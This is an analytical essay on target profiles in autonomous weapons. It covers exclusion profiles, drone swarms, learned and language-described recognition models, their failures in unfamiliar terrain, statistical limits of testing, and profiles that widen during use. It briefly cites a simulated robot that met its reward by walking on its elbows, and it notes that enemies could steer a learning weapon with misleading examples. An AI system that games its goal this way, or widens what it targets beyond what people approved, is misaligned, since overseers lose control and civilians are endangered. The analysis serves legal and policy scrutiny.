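An exclusion profile goes further than Brimstone's rejection of buses, which only helps the missile decide whether an object is an armoured vehicle. It applies to the surroundings of an object the weapon has already matched to a target profile. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found that existing systems could not detect whether civilians surrounded a target.

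Article 36 objects that such a weapon adds uncertainty, because the commander would need to know what matches the exclusion profile as well as what matches the target profile. Matching against an exclusion profile can go wrong in the same ways. Something harmless might resemble an ambulance and stop a legitimate strike. A real ambulance might not match the profile if it is an ordinary van whose markings are hidden by dust.

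The objection about uncertainty applies when a weapon keeps searching for targets after an exclusion profile, such as "unless y is near", makes it hold fire. A loitering munition that holds fire over one target may fly on and strike another, perhaps of a different type, so the exclusion profile can redirect a strike and endanger people who would otherwise have been safe. If the weapon shuts down when it detects y, the exclusion profile can only prevent strikes and should not endanger anyone new.

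Article 36's other main objection is that a weapon that spares only what it recognises as protected puts the burden on civilians to make themselves recognisable. In practice, this reverses the law's presumption that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. If fighters learned that a red cross stopped certain weapons, they would also have a reason to misuse it. The SGR-A1, a retired South Korean sentry gun, illustrates the problem with relying on recognition. It could reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, although a human operator decided whether to fire. A wounded soldier who cannot raise his arms has equal legal protection but would not match that sign.

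Users may also attack more often because they trust the safeguard. Suppose, for illustration, that an exclusion profile prevents 60% of unintended hits and commanders then launch three times as many attacks. Unintended hits would rise by 20%, and any increase beyond two and a half times as many attacks would cancel the benefit. Article 36 suggests that users should estimate civilian harm as if the exclusion profile did not work, so that the profile can reduce harm but never justify an extra strike.

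Article 36 gives an easier case, in which a ship's missile defence stops firing when the radar signature of a passing aircraft is about to cross the line of fire. The same problems exist here, but they are manageable because aircraft can appear near a ship in only a limited number of recognisable ways. It adds the condition that the crew must not use this feature as a reason to leave the system on continuously or to supervise it less.

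Users can also exclude places in advance. Boulanin and colleagues describe no-strike lists that mark schools, hospitals or areas where civilians are likely to be. The weapon can then avoid a hospital using only its own location, without having to identify the building. But these lists go out of date and cannot include a moving ambulance.

### Groups of weapons

Several target types can also be active when several weapons work together. The GGE's draft characterization of December 2025 covers a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons". *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a set of scenarios from the UN's disarmament research institute, uses this wording as its working definition. On this reading, a group of drones can be one weapon system, and its matched set includes everything that any armed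 member would strike.

Drones in a group may carry different sensors and warheads. Kayser and Pletsch describe groups in which some drones look for targets, others jam defences and others attack. They think the number of drones that can apply force matters more than the total, because an unarmed scout raises fewer legal and moral questions.

A scout's mistakes can still matter if it passes its detections on. Suppose a scout wrongly flags 10% of civilian vehicles, and an armed drone, checking with its own sensor, would wrongly confirm 5% of civilian vehicles. If their errors are independent, only 0.5% of civilian vehicles would pass both checks. If the armed drone accepts the scout's report without checking, the rate is 10%, however narrow the armed drone's own profile is. If both use similar cameras and the same software, the second check will tend to repeat the first one's errors, so the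 rate could be close to 5%. Sharing data can thus make a group more or less discriminating than its members. Kayser and Pletsch also warn of error cascades, in which one drone's malfunction changes the behaviour of others.

Groups of weapons can also redistribute their tasks. Brimstone missiles fired in a salvo can do this in a modest but useful way, coordinating so that they don't all hit the same vehicle. *What are collaborative weapons*, an explainer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, gives a more ambitious hypothetical example. A dozen networked bombs are launched towards one destination, and when new intelligence arrives they change their own coordinates so that four go to the original location, four to another and four to a newly identified target. The example is more about locations than target profiles, but the user would have assessed only one of the three places struck.

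Moving a drone between areas would be more complicated with mixed profiles. A user might accept the supply-lorry profile over an empty training ground but only the armoured-vehicle profile over a nearby town. If the group moves a drone from the training ground to the town, it should lose its permission to strike lorries, so the user needs to tie each profile to a place as well as to a drone.

Much of this was still in the future when these surveys appeared. Kayser reported in 2021 that people controlled most swarms remotely or programmed them in advance. Two years later, the Israeli Legion-X, which combines ground vehicles and aircraft, still required an operator to approve each engagement.

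### One attack or several

Article 36 warns against merging distinct military objectives into one. A long list of target types makes this tempting. Article 36 also argues that a weapon should not go from one attack to the next without a new human decision. If "an attack" can mean everything a weapon does in a day, one judgement at the start would cover strikes that have little to do with each other.

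Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack begins when the user activates the weapon, because from then on any object in the area that fits the profile is directly endangered. This makes the warning more pressing. With three types active, a single activation endangers tanks, rocket launchers and supply lorries together, and a commander could describe the result as one attack on "enemy vehicles". Boulanin and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, and they list restrictions on the type of target among the controls a user should have.

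The same target types can make up one objective or several. A tank company may travel with its own anti-aircraft vehicles and fuel lorries. A commander who has located that column can reasonably judge it as a whole, even though the weapon needs three profiles to strike all of it. If the same three types are scattered across a province, the commander has to make separate judgements, and a weapon that moves from one type to the next without stopping leaves no time for them.

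## Target profiles learned from data

People wrote the criteria for most of the profiles described so far, such as a weight, a speed or a list of radar signals. To make a learned profile, engineers instead collect images or radar returns, label the ones that show a target, and train a model to reproduce the labels. Researchers once designed by hand the features that a recognition system looked for, but neural networks now dominate the field, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced a large collection of radar images of vehicles. Some models can keep learning during a mission, but this section covers only those whose training ends before launch.

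### From examples to a boundary

A model might be trained to recognise tanks in radar images. Each image is a grid of brightness values, perhaps 128 by 128. The model is a very long formula, with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, that turns the grid into a score between 0 and 1. At first the scores are arbitrary. During training, a program compares each score with the image's label (1 for a tank, 0 for anything else) and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the examples, images that resemble the labelled tanks usually score high, even though no one has specified tracks, a turret or a gun barrel.

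The designers then choose a threshold *t*, and the weapon treats an image *x* as a match when its score *s*(*x*) is at least *t*. The images that score exactly *t* form the boundary between "target" and "not target". Raising *t* can only remove images from the profile, and lowering it can only add them.

Many systems do this in two stages, which *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) calls detection and classification. Detection finds the places in a large scene where there might be a target, and classification determines what each object is. Each stage can have its own threshold.

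The effect on breadth is easy to illustrate with the earlier area of 20 military and 300 civilian vehicles. The figures are again invented.

| Threshold | Military matches | Civilian matches | Civilian share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 19 | 30 | 61% |
| 0.90 | 16 | 3 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 11 | 0.3 | 3% |

The threshold works like the stiffness of the spring in a mine, except that someone can change it in software. A score of 0.9 means that the image resembles the training examples of targets in whatever respects the formula measures, not that there is a 90% chance the object is a target.

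### Why nobody can list the matches

It is easy to calculate the score of a given image, but hard to turn the threshold into a readable list of everything that scores above it. The rule is the whole formula, and a single parameter rarely corresponds to a property that a person would recognise. Testing every possible image is also impossible in practice. A grid of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 levels of brightness allows about 10^39,457 different images. Nearly all are noise, but there are still far too many realistic ones to test, with every vehicle at every angle in every kind of weather and terrain.

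Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation with a defence branch, describe the consequences for armed forces in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Engineers can systematically check how a rule-based system might fail because its rules are explicit, but they can only observe what a learned model does on a finite set of test images. An army that buys the model from a company may not even know which examples it was trained on.

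Heat maps give partial insight by marking the parts of an image that contributed most to a score, but a person has to look through many of them to find a pattern. Alblas and colleagues tried to automate the search by having other AI models group the test images and describe what each group had in common. This worked fairly well on photographs of dogs to which they had added artificial snow, rain and blur. But when they tried it on images of military vehicles in three videos from Ukraine, the method mostly grouped the images by source video. Its description of the worst group, where the recogniser was right only 44% of the time, didn't mention the footage's poor quality. Alblas and colleagues conclude that such tools may speed up human inspection but cannot yet replace it.

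### Opacity and breadth

A target profile is opaque if its user cannot tell what it matches, which is a separate problem from breadth. An anti-vehicle mine on a farm road has a broad profile but not an opaque one, because the user knows that a tractor will set off the mine.

A learned profile can also be broad without its opacity mattering much. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested detectors with a single "vehicle" category that covered tanks, lorries, cars and buses. They did not intend these detectors for use in operations, where a person would have to judge which vehicles were a threat. But if a weapon did use such a category, its user would know that it matched civilian cars, even without knowing how the network recognised them.

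The opposite case is a system that recognises ships, used over a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships. The user may have no idea which features produce a match, but there is almost nothing else there for the profile to match.

The opacity of a learned target profile matters mainly because it hides how wide a range of objects the profile will match. A user can predict from the design of a magnetic fuze that a tractor will set it off. To predict what a learned profile will match, the user needs test results and has to trust that they still apply where the weapon will be used.

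In 2019, Article 36 put two separate questions to governments, one about users who do not know which physical characteristics will produce a match, and the other about users who do not know what else, apart from the intended targets, will match. Good testing could answer the second without the first. It might show that one lorry in 200 matches without showing why. An explanation tool could do the reverse, by showing that the model relies on the shape of the turret but not how many things on the local roads have a similar shape. A commander most needs to know what else will match, but knowing which characteristics produce a match becomes important when the weapon is used somewhere nobody has tested it.

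### Recognising the background

A model uses whatever features separate the labels in its training data, and these may have nothing to do with the target. The best recent evidence for this comes from synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground at night and through cloud. The standard test for more than 25 years has been MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Neural networks now score about 99% on it.

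In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) removed the vehicle from each 128-by-128-pixel image by blanking out the central 96 by 96 pixels, then trained and tested a network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground evidently differed enough between vehicle types for the network to tell them apart. Other researchers had reported the same weakness in MSTAR as early as 2004, but the dataset remained the standard test for another two decades.

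The newer ATRNet-STAR collection has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five different scenes, which its makers hoped would reduce the problem. Shaya's network still scored 63.3% when a blank square replaced the vehicle, compared with 90.8% for the whole image and 2.5% for guessing. Because the square's position might have been a clue, he also trained a network on the position alone, which scored only 5.2%.

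He then trained networks on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them in a factory area, a town and woodland.

| Input to the network | Accuracy on familiar scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing the background raised accuracy on new scenes by eight points. But the network given only the vehicle was still wrong about 70% of the time, so the background accounts for only part of the loss of accuracy. A larger model, first trained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better. It relied more on the background than the ordinary network did and scored 16.8% on the new scenes.

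These are not false-positive rates, because telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a tank from everything else, and mistaking one family car for another would not make a weapon fire. But the same mechanism could easily affect a weapon. If most of the tanks in the training images stand on muddy ranges and most of the cars on asphalt, mud may raise the score for "tank", and a tractor in a wet field would then score higher than it should. Alblas and colleagues suspect that military data are especially prone to this, because military vehicles appear in much less varied surroundings than the objects in ordinary photographs.

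### New terrain, weather and sensors

Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. Shaya trained networks on images taken at some downward angles and tested them at others, keeping the total number of training images the same. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. He did not test whether a much larger collection would.

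Detectors also lose accuracy when they are used outside the region they were trained on. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to differences in roads, vehicles, lighting and camera settings. Its partial remedy uses an image-generating model to reduce the differences between the training region and the new one, which improved precision by 4 to 23% over detectors trained only on the original region. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested detectors for landmines lying on the surface. The ranking of the detectors changed between familiar and unfamiliar terrain, and larger models were not consistently more robust. An army that buys the detector with the best score on a standard test may therefore not get the best one for the region where it will fight.

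A change of camera can be just as damaging. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) trained detectors on several sets of heat images and tested each on the others. Those trained on greyscale images scored below 0.1 out of 1 on a set that showed heat in false colour. Detectors trained on the false-colour set did considerably better on the other sets. The sets also differed in scenery and camera position, so colour may not fully explain the difference.

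*Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) tested how distance and weather affect the ability of general-purpose AI models to name vehicles in military images. The team came from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory. When GPT-4o was given a list of possible answers and told to reason in steps, it was right about 73% of the time at both 1,000 and 2,000 metres, but only 36% of the time between 3,000 and 5,000 metres. Simulated rain over an artificial desert had a much smaller effect, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy from 64% to 61% when it had no list of answers. In one rain-blurred picture it called a tank a boat, and its reasoning cited the surrounding water. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in this study, so its percentages are out of date, but the mislabelled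 tank is still a good example of a background determining the answer.

Results on footage from an actual war are rare. Alblas and colleagues had a model choose the best label for 289 images of vehicles cut from the three Ukrainian videos. It was right 81% of the time on one video and 88% on another, but only 45% on the third, a drop that testing on the first two alone would not have revealed.

The loss was smaller for *YOLOatr* (2025), a system that recognises military vehicles by their heat. It scored 98% in one comparison and 85.5% in a harder one, which apparently tested it at longer distances than those in its training data.

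A loss of accuracy does not always endanger civilians. In the drone study, most detectors missed more than half of the drones even on familiar data, which makes a weapon ineffective but does not broaden its target profile. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a civilian system that can decline to answer. On 311 unfamiliar roadside images, its score for minivans fell from 0.91 to 0.72, almost entirely because it declined 25% of the time instead of 2.4%. If a weapon behaved this way in an unfamiliar place, its additional errors would mostly be failures to fire. Designers can aim for this behavior, but the evidence on unfamiliar objects suggests they cannot rely on it.

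### Objects missing from the training data

A typical classifier has a fixed list of types and divides its total score among them. If an object isn't any of the listed types, one of them still gets the highest score. The usual safeguard is to reject any object whose highest score is too low, on the assumption that unfamiliar objects get low scores.

Confidence thresholds often fail to reject unfamiliar objects. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested a classifier on photographs of birds, including species left out of its training. The classifier wrongly accepted 16% of the unfamiliar birds as a species it knew. Among the unfamiliar birds it had scored at 0.9 or more, it accepted 44%. A high threshold removes doubtful cases, but not confident mistakes about things that closely resemble a known type. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models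 Robustness* (2025) likewise says it is often unrealistic to expect a single threshold to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly.

Shaya's last experiment used a library with gaps, which is closer to military practice. Thirty of his 40 vehicle types had training images at the test angle, and the other ten had images only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network recognised those ten 9% of the time. When none of the 40 types had images at the test angle, the figure was 22%, so adding those images for the other thirty made recognition of the ten worse. The network labelled nearly 90% of the ten types' images as one of the thirty well-covered types, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. It was right 69% of the time on the well-covered types, and an operator watching those results would have thought it was working reasonably well.

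The ten types were missing only at that angle, so the experiment does not show what happens when the network encounters a type of vehicle it was never trained on. An army has an obvious reason to collect images of enemy vehicles first, from every side, and to leave local vans and farm lorries until later. The experiment suggests that if a weapon's library is thorough on tanks and patchy on civilian traffic, the weapon is likely to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones.

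The angle of the system's own image is always known, so as a simple precaution Shaya proposes that the system calculate how far that angle is from the nearest library image of each type, and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. An autonomous weapon has no analyst after activation, so the equivalent rule would be to hold fire.

An enemy may also try to mislead a learned profile. *ARMOR* (2026) found that deliberate deception lowered the confidence of a detector for aerial images even when the detector had defences against it. The immediate effect is that a weapon fails to recognise real targets.

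### Targets described in words

Some newer models need no training examples of the target. A user types a description, and the model finds objects in the image that fit it. Researchers, including some at defence laboratories, are studying these models for military target recognition. For example, *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested how well nine models that match images to text could classify 18 types of military vehicle when parts of each vehicle were hidden. None of the studies covered here describes a weapon that strikes based on a written description.

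In *An Iterative Feedback Mechanism for Improving Natural Language Class Descriptions*, Kim, Karker and colleagues (2025) discuss a recognition system they are working on at Draper Laboratory, an American engineering company. Its attraction is that users can define a new target in the field just before a mission, without retraining the system. The difficulty, they point out, is that a soldier who asks for "tanks" in the middle of a battle may not think of water tanks, propane tanks or fish tanks.

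Their experiment tested whether users could improve a description. Six people started from "a jet plane" and tried to make a model pick out fighter jets in 75 pictures that also contained airliners. When they added distinguishing details, average performance fell slightly in each of three rounds and ended about 7% below the starting point. Adding a "sharp-pointed nose" lowered the score, even though it is a sensible way to tell a fighter from an airliner, and so did telling the system to disregard airline logos. Removing irrelevant concepts from a list that the software offered raised performance by 13 to 17%. But the starting score was low, at 0.149 out of 1, and a second model, YOLO-World, made no correct detections.

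YOLO-World did comparatively well in the study by Liezenga and colleagues, where it only had to find people and vehicles. They ran eight families of ready-made detectors on 3,316 frames of new military footage from France and Norway, which could not have been in any public model's training data. YOLO-World reached an average precision of 27%, and the best detector reached 29%. Missed objects, false detections and badly drawn boxes all lower this score. Some detectors lost points for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box, which would hardly matter in combat. Even so, the team, which included researchers from the arms manufacturers Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt, concluded that training on similar military images is still crucial.

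A single word can make a target profile much broader. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) found that adding "boat" to a search for "ship" also brought in small recreational craft. Ranasinghe and colleagues noticed that different keywords changed the confidence scores for the same image, which made it hard to choose a threshold. A threshold that gives a narrow profile with one wording may therefore give a broad one with another. Researchers have begun to measure this problem, and *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) sets out a benchmark for whether phrases with the same meaning find the same objects.

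Anyone can read a written description, but the boundary it sets between targets and non-targets is as hard to inspect as that of any other learned profile. Every new description also creates a new, untested profile, so if users may write their own, it becomes very difficult to approve each profile before use. A list of approved phrases, each tested with a fixed threshold, would preserve that safeguard but remove most of the flexibility.

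### What a test can prove

Nobody can tell how broad a learned profile is from its design, so testers have to find out by experiment. Suppose they show the system 3,000 civilian vehicles and it matches none of them. If the false-positive rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3,000. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 0.1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about one in 1,000, but they cannot conclude that it is zero.

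In general, *n* trials without a failure give an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* on the failure rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this rule to ordinary software and finds that certifying a rate of one failure in a billion would take about three billion clean runs. In the earlier area with 3,000 civilian vehicles, a rate of 0.1% would allow three civilian matches beside the narrow profile's 16 military ones, so civilian vehicles would make up 16% of all matches.

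With one false positive in 3,000 trials, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%, and testers would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 0.1%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) finds that, for driving software, the extra testing needed after a failure depends on what the assessor already knew and on whether the possible types of failure are known. If engineers retrain the model to remove the fault, they have a new profile and must start testing again.

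If testers set the threshold just above the highest civilian score after seeing the results, they will always report no false positives. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that choosing the threshold afterwards can make a system look more reliable than it would in a test with a threshold fixed in advance.

Independent trials are also hard to obtain. Successive frames of a video show the same vehicle in the same light, and radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. Three thousand images of 30 vehicles may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which, even with no errors, would put the upper limit on the error rate at almost 10%. The French and Norwegian footage contains more than 10,000 labelled objects, but they come from only 80 videos at two sites. If each video counted as one trial, a perfect result would show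 only that the error rate was below about 4%.

All of this assumes that the test resembles the place of use. If the mix of objects differs, testers can sometimes correct for it by re-weighting the results according to how often each situation is likely to occur, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes. If 2,900 of 3,000 test vehicles were cars, with no false positives, and 100 were lorries, with two, the overall false-positive rate is 0.07%. On a supply road where 80% of the traffic is lorries, the expected rate is 1.6%, or 24 times as high. Re-weighting works only for situations that the test included, so it can't produce a rate for snow if all the test images were taken in summer.

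### Whether to ban them

Moyes, writing for Article 36 in November 2019, proposed a ban on weapons with learned profiles when commanders don't know which characteristics will actually trigger force. He argues that without this knowledge, a commander cannot judge whether an area contains things that will produce false positives. He also worries that the profile may carry over unnoticed biases from the training data.

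People could disagree about how much this wording would prohibit. Read strictly, it would prohibit almost any neural network, because nobody knows the criteria the network really uses. Read more loosely, it could allow a learned profile if tests had established well enough what else the profile matches and where. The looser reading addresses Moyes's practical concern, but only for places like those in the tests.

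Joshua Hughes, then a doctoral researcher in law at Lancaster University, reached a similar position in a book chapter on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. He argues that such systems cannot grasp the context of an attack and that people can hardly follow how they reach a result, so they may appear to work as intended when they do not. A network that scores 99% partly by recognising the grass fits that description well. Hughes allows that fully autonomous weapons could use deep learning lawfully in some very narrow circumstances, but opposes it otherwise unless the systems become explainable and able to take context into account. (Whether opacity can make a weapon unlawful in itself is a question for weapon review.)

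The argument for learned profiles is that they may protect civilians better. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, notes that deep learning can draw distinctions that no human could write down as rules, and that it helps target recognition systems avoid false alarms in complex surroundings. Hua would judge a weapon by whether it will predictably comply with the law, and would require designers to make compliance as likely as they can rather than settle for an acceptable level. Hua argues mostly against requiring human approval before each attack, and does not compare these weapons with mines or heat-seeking munitions. Hua also concedes that preparing a system for every eventuality might take impossibly large amounts of data.

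In familiar conditions, learned profiles do better than crude triggers. On MSTAR, a network still scored 98.5% with the background blanked out, so the image of the vehicle itself contains plenty of information for telling types apart. A magnetic fuze would fire under nearly all of 300 civilian vehicles. A learned profile with a false-positive rate of 1% would match three of them, and if unfamiliar surroundings raised that rate tenfold, it would still match only 30.

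That arithmetic doesn't settle the matter, because the user of the learned profile cannot tell when it has become ten or fifty times worse. The magnetic fuze fails often, but its failures are easy to foresee, so armies can fence off the ground. As with exclusion profiles, commanders who trust a weapon may also use it more freely, perhaps among civilian traffic where nobody would knowingly leave a magnetic fuze.

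One way to keep part of the benefit is to require both a learned match and a written condition. For example, a weapon might be allowed to strike only objects that emit a listed military radar signal and that the network also recognises as radar vehicles. The network can then only narrow the set of objects that meet the written condition. If it fails and accepts everything, the weapon is exactly as broad as that condition, which the user can understand in advance. A user who would accept the written condition alone in that area can therefore accept the combination. This would answer much of Moyes's objection, but it does not help distinguish a tank from a lorry when they differ only in appearance, because no simple written condition separates them and the user would have to rely on the network alone.

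## Profiles that change after activation

The learned profiles described so far are fixed before launch. Their users may not know everything that will match, but the profile in the weapon is at least the one that people tested. If the profile can change during use, the weapon may select targets with a profile that nobody has tested.

### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Illustration | Publicly known in weapons in service? |
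|---|---|---|
| Learning during a mission | A drone adds every vehicle it classifies as a tank to its stored examples of tanks | No |
| Building a profile | A weapon with orders to defend a bridge works out for itself which vehicles are threats | No |
| Data from other machines | One drone sends the others a new heat signature to search for | Only for positions and tasks |
| Updates by people between missions | Technicians add a new radar signal to a library | Yes |

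Updates by people are routine for weapons with target libraries, such as Norway's Naval Strike Missile.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which drew on a meeting of technical experts, distinguishes off-line learning, where training stops before use, from online learning, where it continues during use. Most civilian applications at the time kept training and use apart, because combining them led to more errors. Autonomous weapons then in service generally ran on simple fixed rules and could not learn. Since then, armed forces may have fielded weapons that can learn, without announcing it.

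Machines already share some data in combat, but this rarely changes a target profile. Coordination between Brimstone missiles in a salvo affects which missile strikes which target, but not what counts as a target. A scout drone that reports a lorry's position to other drones does not change their profile either. It would do so only if it sent them a new description of what to look for.

In the most speculative case, the user would give the weapon a goal and the weapon would build its own profile of what to strike. The ICRC illustrates the risk with a simulated six-legged robot that researchers rewarded for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. The robot learned to flip over and walk on its elbows, which met the goal in a way nobody intended. A weapon given the goal of defending a bridge might likewise develop criteria that its user would never have approved.

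### How learning can widen a profile

During a mission, nobody tells the weapon whether it has classified a vehicle correctly, so it can learn about targets only by treating its own classifications as correct. Machine-learning researchers call this self-training.

In an invented example, a drone measures engine heat on a scale from 0 to 100. Its stored examples of tanks lie between 70 and 80, and it matches anything within 5 points of a stored example, so its profile runs from 65 to 85. It circles without firing over an area with 300 civilian vehicles and 16 military vehicles that match throughout, and it stores every match as a new example of a tank. A hot lorry at 66 matches, and storing it extends the profile down to 61. A second lorry at 62 now matches, and storing that one extends the profile to 57, so a van at 58 also matches.

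| Latest vehicle stored | Lower limit of the profile | Civilian matches | Civilian share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 3 | 16% |
| Lorry at 66 | 61 | 12 | 43% |
| Lorry at 62 | 57 | 30 | 65% |
| Van at 58 | 53 | 70 | 81% |

Only the first error was possible under the original profile. The second and third each happened because the drone had stored the previous error, and every error put more civilian vehicles at risk from the next one.

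The result depends heavily on the learning rule. Suppose the drone instead matched anything within 10 points of the average of 20 stored examples, and that average was 75. The profile would again start at 65 to 85, but storing the lorry at 66 would move the lower limit only to about 64.6. The lorry at 62 would not match, and the process would stop there. The upper limit would also drop slightly, so the drone might begin to miss the hottest tanks.

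Neural networks follow neither rule exactly, but they show the same kind of feedback. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) found that a network trained on its own predictions also learns its mistakes, becoming more confident in them and harder to correct. In *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues studied a common version in which a "teacher" model labels new data and a "student" model trains on the labels. The team, from Ohio State University and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes students repeatedly learning the teacher's errors, which stalls progress after a few rounds. *Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization* (2022) calls the accumulation of errors a "positive feedback loop".

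However, accuracy does not always fall. *FlexSSL* (2023) tracked the accuracy of a model's own labels across rounds of self-training. When the model began with plenty of correct labels, accuracy started high, then fluctuated and declined. When correct labels were scarce, accuracy rose slowly but never became high. An army would presumably deploy a weapon only after thorough training, which resembles the first case, where accuracy declined. But a weapon in unfamiliar terrain might be closer to the second case, where a fixed profile also performs badly.

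Test-time training, in which a model adapts to the data it receives in use, is the nearest civilian equivalent to a weapon that learns on a mission. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023) found that self-training alone could make such a model worse after enough new samples. It addressed this by discarding the less confident labels and keeping the new data aligned with the original training data. *FlexSSL* instead weighted each label, and hardly any errors accumulated.

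These remedies would reduce the risk for a weapon, but perhaps not enough. Discarding doubtful labels does not remove confident mistakes, which were common in the test on unfamiliar birds described earlier. A drone could hardly carry out another remedy from the 2022 study in the middle of a mission, because it involves dividing the new data into two halves, training on them alternately and restarting the model from random values before each round.

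None of this research was about weapons, and it mostly measured accuracy rather than how broad a single category became. It shows that errors can reinforce themselves, but those errors might narrow a weapon's target profile, making it miss tanks, just as easily as widen it. An enemy who knew that a weapon learned from what its sensors detected might also try to steer that learning by deliberately showing it misleading examples. The ICRC mentions a Microsoft chatbot that kept learning after its release and was soon expressing extremist views.

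### The profile the user approved

Before launch, the commander in the example could reasonably have estimated that three civilian vehicles would match the target profile. After three errors, 70 matched. The estimate was correct for the profile at launch, but the drone was no longer using that profile.

Writing for Article 36 in 2019, Moyes argued that if a weapon refines its profile during use, the commander's legal judgement was not based on the conditions under which the weapon actually applies force. If the weapon builds the profile itself, he argued, the commander had nothing definite to judge.

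New civilian traffic can also make the commander's estimate wrong for a weapon with a fixed profile, but the commander can learn about traffic from maps, patrols and the time of day, and can shorten the mission if traffic is likely to change. To predict how a profile will change, the commander would need to know which objects the weapon will meet and in what order. If the same three vehicles had passed the drone in the opposite order, once each, only the lorry at 66 would have matched. The lower limit would have ended at 61 instead of 53, with 12 civilian matches instead of 70.

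The argument is weaker against a weapon that can only narrow its profile. Everything it matched later would also have matched at launch, so the commander's estimate of three civilian matches would remain an upper limit. The civilian share of matches could still rise if the weapon dropped tanks from its profile and kept the lorries. Moyes's suggested ban on profiles that change during use makes no exception for weapons that can only narrow them.

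### Weapons that set their own goals

In a March 2019 statement to the GGE, quoted by Article 36, Germany counted only systems capable of the most radical changes as autonomous. These are the systems mentioned earlier, which work "without reference to a set of pre-defined goals" and decide for themselves how to proceed. Germany wanted to distinguish them from automatic systems, whose behaviour it considered more predictable.

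Moyes replied that the German definition amounts to worrying only about weapons that define their own target profiles, assuming that a weapon with its own goals would also choose its own targets. He found it unsatisfactory as a starting point because it draws a line through a larger group of weapons before anyone has described that group. Landmines already raise the problems of describing a target to a machine and of not knowing when and where force will fall. But he thought Germany had identified something that states should prohibit, and his scheme includes the German definition as one of several limits within a broad category.

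The German wording would also leave out some weapons that change their profiles, because a weapon can do this without setting its own goal. People set the goal of the drone that stores lorries as tanks, which is to find tanks. Even the weapon defending the bridge, which invented its own profile, did not set its own goal. A weapon that can set its own profile can strike things that nobody approved, even if people set its goal.

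Germany also called that year for human control over all future lethal weapons, according to PAX's *Convergence?* (2019), a survey of European positions. Germany said such control requires a person to know enough about the machine, its surroundings and how the two are likely to interact. A weapon that rewrites its own profile would probably not meet that requirement, even if it did not set its own goals.

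The definition also had critics in Germany. In *Diplomats vs. Robots* (2020), a Völkerrechtsblog post, the doctoral researcher Lorenz Rubner reports that an expert at a parliamentary hearing called the defence ministry's version too narrow. Rubner thought the similar one submitted to the GGE left questions open. In a later paper, Germany (2024) referred more generally to the use of autonomous functions in weapons, and said that formulating the elements of an instrument was an urgent goal.

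The Netherlands had taken a broader position in 2019. PAX quotes its view that existing law already prohibits fully autonomous weapons that can change their own goals or "alter pre-programmed conditions and parameters". The quoted words appear to cover the drone in the example, since the range of heat it matches is a pre-programmed condition. Luxembourg, whose concern was closer to Germany's, argued that a weapon without limits on its tasks, targets, surroundings or time could redefine its mission and reach conclusions that people could not foresee.

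### Whether one review is enough

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state to review any new weapon it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so they have to be able to predict what it will do. According to the ICRC, a state that modifies a weapon in a way that alters its function or effects must review it again. The ICRC applies this requirement to machine learning that changes how a weapon selects or engages targets.

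If every modification requires a new review, a weapon that learned in flight would need a new review in flight, which is impossible. A government might answer that the original review approved the weapon's ability to change, so the later changes were not modifications. Moyes anticipated this reply and thought it would badly undermine the purpose of reviews. What counts as a target is central to understanding a weapon, and reviewers would have approved the weapon without knowing what its target profile would become.

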